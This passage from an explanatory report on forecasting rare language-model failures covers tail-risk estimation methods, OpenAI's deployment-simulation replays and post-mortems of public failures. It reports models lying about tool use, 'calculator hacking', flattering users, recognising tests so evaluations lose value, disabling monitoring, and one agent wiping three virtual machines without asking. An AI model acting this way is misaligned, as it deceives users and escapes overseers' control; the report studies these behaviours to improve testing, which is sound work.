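Across all these settings, the straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time (unrelated to the 72% in the table). For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The straight-line forecast tended to overestimate, which is the safer mistake for a developer.

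A factor of ten is a generous margin. If 72% of the forecasts fell within it and the average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably had little practical importance, because the forecast and actual probabilities of producing one exact sentence were usually both tiny.

The method did better at estimating what share of requests will routinely cause the failure when none in the test did, which is closer to what a manager would ask. For this estimate, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single revealing word. The average error was a factor of about six (0.8 powers of ten), compared with about 2,000 to 10,000 (3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten) for the bell curve. A moderate error in the highest scores becomes very large when converted into a frequency.

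They also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku using only its responses. They sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten. This test was easier because a failure that shows up in 100 responses is not very rare. Counting responses would not have worked for refund promises that appear in one letter out of 100,000. With 1,000 requests and 100 letters for each, the team would expect to see one invented refund, but the method needs ten requests with a measurable probability.

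Vendors may be more interested in an experiment on system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into a product such as a health assistant. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst of many such prompts was to make Claude choose a harmful action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. Their average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. Developers would most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the harmful answer the likelier one, and in those cases the method had only a small advantage, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18.

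All these experiments drew the test inputs and the later inputs from the same source, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Predicting failures across ChatGPT's billions of daily messages from 1,000 test requests would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but checking would require generating millions or billions of responses.

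### When the test leaves out a kind of input

The line can describe only the kinds of input in the test. A test of 1,000 conversations with the letter assistant will almost certainly contain no pasted email thread, so the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary requests. A forecast based on them will miss the cases where the assistant copies refund terms from a thread.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the forecast's error into several parts. Chance variation among the test inputs usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of input, the forecast will be too low, possibly by a great deal. Fitting the line differently cannot correct this last error when the ordinary requests contain no information about the rare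 ones.

In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a small model to keep a password secret and collected attempts to extract it. A computer search had optimised 0.32% of these attempts to break the model. A test set of 44 attempts had about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised ones, while a later set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The researchers designed the experiment so that the forecast would usually be too low.

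They found the same error with prompts that nobody had designed for the purpose. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. Their worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others, and the forecast was still about 60 times too low.

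Jones and colleagues found the opposite tendency. This may be because their 100,000 requests for each substance all came from the same instruction to the same model, so a small sample was more likely to include every important kind of request. Real users' requests are more varied, so a vendor should be wary of a reassuring forecast from a small set of real conversations.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast. They trained it so that a line fitted to a small test set would correctly predict the highest scores in a larger one. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the training hadn't used, and made leaks much less likely. But a failure can also become easier to predict because it has become more common. When they left out a safeguard, training made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest probability of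 a leak from about 11% to more than 50%.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates the rate of failures that are rare among a model's possible responses to the same request. Testers sample responses from an altered model that fails often, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for the alteration.

Suppose the letter assistant invents a refund in one letter out of 100,000, and an altered version does so in one out of ten. The failure is 10,000 times as common in the altered version, so each failing letter should count as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If the team generates 1,000 letters with the altered version and 100 of them fail, the estimate is

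(100 / 1,000) × (0.00001 / 0.1) = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. The number of failing letters will vary by chance, which makes the estimate uncertain by about 10%. Direct sampling would need roughly 10 million letters for the same precision.

The example seems to assume its own answer, because the weight includes the rate that the team wants to know. With real text, testers don't need this rate. They can calculate the probability of any particular letter under both models by multiplying its token probabilities, even though they don't know how many other letters would fail. The estimate is the average, over all the letters sampled from the altered model, of

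(1 if the letter fails, 0 if not) × P(letter | original model) / P(letter | altered model)

This average is correct in the long run if the altered model can produce every failing letter that the original can, but a single test may still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model invents a cash refund in two letters per million and a voucher in eight per million. The altered model invents a cash refund in one letter out of ten, but invents a voucher no more often than before. Among 1,000 altered letters, there is a 99% chance that none will contain an invented voucher, and the team will then estimate about two failures per million instead of the true ten. If one voucher does appear, it will have a weight of one, and the estimate will jump to about 1,000 per million.

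Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and note that long responses make the weights less stable. Each token contributes its own ratio, so if the altered model makes each of a letter's 300 tokens 1% more likely, the whole letter becomes about 20 times as likely. Real savings are therefore much smaller than in the simple example.

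The grader's false alarms remain a problem too. About 900 of the 1,000 altered letters are good, and each has a weight slightly above one. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises to about a hundred times the true rate. But a person looking for false alarms has to check only the flagged letters, of which there are about 100.

### Steering a model towards failure

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful requests. They used a technique called activation steering to make harmful responses more likely. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it was writing. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities,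 or used the altered model for only the first part of each response.

They first showed that testing one response per request can miss many failures. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and took one response to each, choosing the most likely token every time. The model responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share also started at 1.6% but rose only to 64%.

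Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five openly available models. It gave similar estimates to direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from about 500 responses. They checked the results against 10,000 directly sampled responses to each request. This check is weak for the rarest failures, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average. The same automated judge graded both sets of responses, so the estimates could agree even if the judge was wrong.

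Each estimate applies to one exact request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. To estimate the letter assistant's failure rate, a team would have to cover the variety of requests that clerks send. It could draw a new request for every altered letter and average the weighted results, but it would still miss inputs as rare as the pasted threads. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by also using extreme value theory to predict the risk of requests they hadn't tested. Such forecasts can also be inaccurate if the test set lacks those rare inputs.

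### Following the failure back to the original model

If reweighting gives unstable results, testers can measure the failure rate in versions of the model altered enough to make failures common, then follow the trend back to the original model. Logit-path extrapolation blends a model with a less safe version of itself. Testers measure the failure rate at several blends, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to the unblended model.

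One experiment used extrapolation on harmful requests that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times in a row, to identify those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling to do this equally well. The experiment tested how well the method sorted requests by risk, so it doesn't show how accurate each estimated rate was.

ALE, which Reichherzer and colleagues tested on insecure code, needs a graded sample at only one strength. It compares token probabilities before and after the training meant to remove a failure, then reverses the change. Suppose this training lowered the odds of an unsafe token against a safe one from 1:100 to 1:1,000. Reversing the change once restores odds of 1:100, and repeating the reversal gives 1:10 and then 1:1.

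ALE first scans ungraded responses at different strengths of the alteration to find one where failures should be common but not universal. In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses at this strength failed. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the failure rate changes as the alteration gets weaker. ALE uses this slope to estimate the rate before and after the corrective training.

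Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of these estimates with independent direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. They used versions of Qwen3-8B, reached rates as low as about one in 100,000, and graded no more than about 1,000 responses at a time. The straight line is an observed pattern, though, so a different failure might not follow it.

The researchers also reweighted the same responses by importance sampling. This was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions with one form of failure. For longer pieces of code, which could fail in several ways, reweighting sometimes gave estimates that were far off, while extrapolation avoided the largest errors. Invented refunds also come in many forms, so the results for longer code may apply better to the letter assistant. Extrapolation is also less sensitive to false alarms. If 12% of responses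 fail at the chosen strength, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones hardly changes the measured rate.

### Reaching one in a billion

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of harmful responses to build the altered model, but a team may have none when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights using a signal that increases as the model gets closer to the failure. They penalise large changes from the original model and monitor the importance weights, so that the altered model is less likely to concentrate on one easily found form of the failure.

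Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, using GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

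The estimates were still rough. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. A true rate of one in 100 million could therefore be estimated as anything from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. For the letter assistant, that range runs from one failure every 67 years to one every three months. Such an estimate would help a manager decide whether a ruinous contract deserved attention, but it would not predict next year's losses.

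Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method leaves the model unchanged. It starts many responses, pauses them partway, and makes extra copies of the beginnings that look likely to end in failure. Suppose a program starts 100 letters, each representing 1% of the total probability, and two of them mention money in the first paragraph. The program replaces those two with 50 copies, which divide the 2% equally and so represent 0.04% each. It reduces the other 98 letters to 50, representing 1.96% each, then continues all 100. If five of the copied letters and none of the others end up with an invented refund, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

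The total probability never changes, so copying the wrong beginnings wastes effort but leaves the estimate right on average. Because every response comes from the original model, a team can also regrade the same responses if it changes its definition of a failure, for example to include vouchers.

An estimate of zero from any of these methods may be wrong. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested small models on inputs that produce a particular token with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over the inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Another method avoided zero estimates by recombining parts of the model's internal activity, but it tended to overestimate the probability.

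Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than this alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the alternative, which overestimated, could do better. A manager worried about ruinous contracts might reasonably prefer it. But if she has to choose which ten of 40 findings to fix, overestimating some of them could lead her to fix the wrong ones.

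### What a vendor can do without the weights

Most of the savings depend on access that a vendor renting a model does not have:

| Method | Models tested | Main result | What testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the riskiest inputs | Claude models | 72% of worst-case forecasts within a factor of ten | Token probabilities, or many responses to each input |
| Importance sampling with steering | Five open models | 10 to 20 times fewer responses, at rates of around 1 in 10,000 | Control of the internal state, and token probabilities |
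| Logit-path extrapolation | Qwen3-4B | Up to 30 times fewer responses to sort requests by risk | All token probabilities for the model and a less safe version |
| ALE | Versions of Qwen3-8B | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000 | All token probabilities before and after corrective training |
| Iterative Unalignment | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Events as rare as 1 in a billion | The weights |
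| Weighted Ensemble | Small and larger language models | More efficient than direct sampling, and right on average | The internal state partway through a response |

A developer can use all of these methods on its own models, and anyone can use them on a model whose weights are public. A vendor could send its prompts and grader to the developer and ask for an estimate. Testing a public model instead would not provide that estimate, because that model may fail at a very different rate.

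A vendor that can see only the model's responses can still measure elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling and extrapolate from the highest ones, if these are large enough to measure. If the provider lets customers supply the beginning of a response, the vendor could in principle also use Weighted Ensemble and choose promising beginnings by their wording instead of the model's internal state.

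With black-box access, importance sampling over inputs reduces the number of samples needed the most. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used templates for school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered. On one template, 82% of the mistakes made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their program records which details appear in failed problems, includes those details more often in the next round, and then weights the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

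For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method needed up to 156 times fewer responses than uniform sampling for the same precision. The reduction was smaller where failures were more random. Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from several runs of each problem, which filters out occasional mistakes. On one template, the method needed 16 times fewer responses with 16 runs per problem, but less than four times fewer with four runs. They also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate the rate reliably. The method therefore suits failures that depend on the input, and will barely reduce the number of responses needed to measure refund promises that appear at random.

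A template for the letter assistant might vary the product, the complaint, the amount of money and any attached text. Suppose the team includes a pasted thread in 500 of 1,000 test conversations, although only one real conversation in 100,000 contains one. Each conversation with a thread then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. If the assistant copies the wrong refund terms in all 500, the estimated failure rate is

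500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

The arithmetic is easy, but the team has to think to test pasted threads and know how often clerks use them. Kim and colleagues could treat every version of a problem as equally likely, whereas a vendor has to get the frequencies from records of real use.

### Failures that nobody has defined

Like direct sampling, all these methods need a grader that can recognise the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests avoiding sampling altogether by estimating a failure rate from a model's internal structure, without first finding an input that causes the failure. This still assumes that someone can build a detector for the catastrophe. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, each of which is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40.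 As with the letter assistant and its checker, assuming independence could make the estimate far too low. In the organisation's experiments, such methods had not yet done better than importance sampling.

Making invented refunds more common may reveal new wordings for them, which the team can use to improve its grader. But it gives the team no reason to expect more unrelated failures, such as letters that commit a client to a ruinous contract.

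## Replaying real conversations before release

If clerks already use an earlier version of the letter assistant, the vendor's records contain the requests they sent, in their real proportions. The vendor can give those requests to a new model and count the bad letters before any customer sees one. OpenAI has tried this method, which it calls deployment simulation, on ChatGPT. It has published what seems to be the most detailed comparison so far between forecasts of a model's failures and their rates after release.

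### Five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
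4. Add these to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every kind of failure, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

This works even if nobody anticipated the pasted threads. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a thread, a sample of 300,000 conversations will contain about three. The search in step 3 still has to detect that the refund terms belong to another company.

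The replay stops after one reply because the user's real next message answered the old model and may make no sense after the new reply. Continuing the conversation requires a simulated user, but *Predicting LLM Safety* reports that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. Simulated users also introduce errors. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which compares simulated users of coding programs, tests them on three replies in a row because each simulated reply builds on the earlier ones.

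### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a web search. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading. The sample excluded business traffic and conversations with attached files, so a similar replay would miss the contract terms that the letter assistant copies from attachments.

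The researchers studied the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not have adjusted these forecasts to fit the results. However, a manager deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

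### Adversarial prompts as a forecast

OpenAI already tested its models on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. It warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content for 21% of the prompts in that category but in only about 0.06% of live responses, a more than 300-fold difference. For sexual content, the rates were 6.7% and 0.11%, a roughly 60-fold difference. A manager who relied on the prompts would have wrongly concluded that harassment was more common than sexual content in live responses.

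The replay was better than the prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Over three releases, the live rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, so most of this evidence is retrospective.

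Three of the six wrong predictions from the test prompts concerned extremism. The extremism prompts had become too easy to show any difference between the four models. All four had a failure rate of 0.0% on them, so the test predicted no change each time. But the failure rate in live use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

Williams and colleagues also converted the prompt results into estimated live rates by fitting a line to three earlier models' results for each kind of failure. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts, and the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The replay estimate was 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4. The replay estimate was closer to the live rate than the prompt-based estimate in six of nine categories, all except harassment, self-harm and violence.

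The overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers had already seen the outcomes when they corrected a mistake that made the prompts look worse than they were, so they do not treat this result as confirmation. The March forecasts had no significant advantage over the prompts.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one. It costs nothing, and it was hard to beat. These are some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

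| Failure | Last model's live rate | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

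To compare the methods, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures among N live responses. A lower loss is better. The replay had a lower loss than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The average depends heavily on a few categories, because misjudging the rate of a common failure by a factor of two adds more to the loss than misjudging the rate of a rare one by the same factor. The replay's lower loss on lying about tools almost exactly offset its higher loss on invented facts, and its higher loss on calculator hacking then made its average worse.

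OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. But the published rates for GPT-5.4 imply that assuming no change in the rates would also have given a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues reply that forecasts are most useful when failure rates change. The replay was closer for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, a manager cannot know beforehand which rates will change that much. If she had taken every forecast that differed from the last model's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5 as a sign of change, she would have had eight such signs for GPT-5.4, and five would have predicted the direction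 correctly. Comparing a replay of the old model with one of the new model is safer, because errors common to both tend to cancel. OpenAI now reports changes this way.

### The calculator hacking miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model opens its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed this behaviour before release. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, which the researchers already knew about.

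For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, falling to 17 cases per million responses. The actual rate was 352 per million, three times that of the previous model.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users send different messages after the release. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. Suppose the letter assistant's forecast is 5 bad letters per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 8, and the live rate is 20. The first two figures come from the same model and replay software, so the change in requests accounts for the factor of 1.6 between them. The last two come from the same model and the same kinds of request, so the difference between the replay and the real product accounts for the factor of 2.5. The two factors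 multiply to give the full error of 4.

For calculator hacking, most of the error came from the replay itself. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated the responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected. Failures that involve a browser are especially likely to be affected by this kind of difference. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

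Even a perfect copy would not remove the remaining error, because live rates also change while the model stays the same. In a typical category, the rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. Replaying only the most recent conversations might help, though the study did not test this directly.

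### Whether the model can tell

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that the model is less likely to recognise them as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked it whether each was real use or a test. They also searched its written reasoning for remarks about being tested or about how it would be graded or monitored.

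| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoned about being in a safety test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer as solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors also make models more likely to classify a conversation as a test, and that this explains the slightly lower figures for the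 replay.

A test that finds no failures can be almost worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test conversations and behaves well in all of those. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, only the 30 that it mistook for real use are evidence of how it treats customers. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is then about one in 10, instead of one in 1,000. If it recognised only 5% of the conversations, 2,850 would still count as evidence.

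The 99% in the example is more pessimistic than the measurements justify. GPT-5.2 could identify the tests when asked, but this does not show that it did so unprompted while working, or that its behaviour changed as a result. However, OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The news site Transformer reported that evaluators at Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way because it recognised the tests so often.

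### Programs that act

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other computers, and the files will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In one case inside OpenAI, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking.

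OpenAI's solution is to have a second model invent the result of each tool call. The researchers gave this model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated ending to the same task. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

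The original record helps less if the new model approaches the task differently, which is when a forecast would be most valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives a lower figure, 42%. The judge was a newer model, so the drop may only mean that it was better at spotting simulations.

In the same report, the replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring found increases of similar size when OpenAI's staff used the new model. This is only a partial check of the forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol rather than from the old model's records.

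### Replay with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. Their predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent records. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, although this behavior did not exist when people wrote those messages.

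WildChat is much less useful for failures connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11. The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

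Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because the doubt behind a confident answer is hard to detect from the answer alone.

Anyone can replay WildChat, so it can also be used to compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four companies this way. Anthropic's automated auditor, Petri, had also scored 11 of these models, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The close agreement is surprising, because Petri generates difficult situations while WildChat mostly contains ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect ordinary failures. If so, a good score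 on either test is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

### Failures that a replay cannot forecast

OpenAI puts the lower limit of its replay at about one failure in 200,000 messages, because rarer failures may not appear in the sample. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that limit would happen 12,500 times a day. The letter assistant's invented refunds, at one in 100,000 conversations, are just above the limit. Its ruinous contracts, at one in 10 million, are far below it, and a replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling. This would not help with failures that arise only when people use new features, because the old records contain no such use.

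A new product has no records to replay. Before the letter assistant's first release, its vendor could use complaints that clerks had answered by hand as inputs. These complaints would show what customers write, but not what clerks will ask the assistant to do, or that clerks will paste old threads into it.

The forecasts also depend on the grader, and checking them after release does not remove this problem because the same grader measures the live rate. If it misses half of all invented refunds both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how well a monitor for coding agents would detect unfamiliar failures. The researchers deleted one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave at least a moderate score to 95% of the serious cases in the missing category,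 but fewer than half scored high enough that people would normally review them.

Many of these graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intentions. According to Transformer, that reasoning is much less informative in GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitor relied on Astra's reasoning, some of the difference could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

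Finally, OpenAI developed the models, chose the failures, supplied the grader and holds the records. Its researchers did publish their registered forecasts and correct mistakes that had favoured their own method. For example, they had entered the last model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. But outsiders cannot recount the failures, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

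OpenAI published its next forecast, for GPT-5.5, before that model's release in April 2026. It then changed the replay so much that by July it could no longer compare the forecast rates fairly with the live rates, so the forecast did not provide a second test.

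## Failures that passed testing

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published post-mortems, reports on what went wrong and why testing missed it, for products that failed in public despite several kinds of testing. Some of these failures were so common that a shortage of test conversations can't explain why the companies missed them.

### Searches that hardly anyone had made

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of bad advice, such as to eat rocks or to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a post from about two weeks after the announcement, that it had red-teamed the feature, tried it on samples of typical queries and tested it on a share of search traffic.

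Practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Google's AI overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software provider had republished, one of the few web pages that dealt with the question. A test on typical queries would almost never include this question, so it would miss the failure even if the system gave the same bad advice every time. A red-teamer who tried silly questions, or searched for subjects on which most available pages were jokes, would have had a better chance of finding it.

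Google found a violation of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. By the rule of three, confirming a rate this low before release would take about 21 million tests without a violation. The figure covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't measure how often answers were wrong. Each query also counts once however many people type it, so the rate doesn't show how many people saw a violation.

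Publicity also changed what people searched for. Google noticed new nonsensical queries that seemed designed to produce errors, so an error rate measured before the screenshots spread would soon have been out of date.

Google said it made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. Tom's Guide reported in *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* that BrightEdge, a search marketing firm, found overviews on 11% of queries, down from 27% at launch. Withdrawing a feature where it works badly is a quick remedy, because engineers don't have to predict each bad answer. The feature's audience has since grown far beyond its 2024 size, to over 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*.

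### Flattery that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual checks before a release. Automated tests cover subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests focus on malicious users but also include high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Experienced staff spend time talking to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, which of two responses they prefer and how much they use it.

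The update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related issues, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

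The A/B test measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded. The company believes its changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

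A small test for flattery would probably have caught the problem. Suppose testers give the old and new models 300 messages in which the user describes a foolish plan. If the old model praises 30 of the plans and the new one praises 90, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish a rate. Replaying real conversations could have supplied more natural messages, but someone would still have had to tell the grader to count excessive agreement as a failure, or the open-ended search would have had to detect it.

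OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

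### Faults in the servers

The model itself was not at fault in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its responses worse:

| Fault | Effect | Period on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
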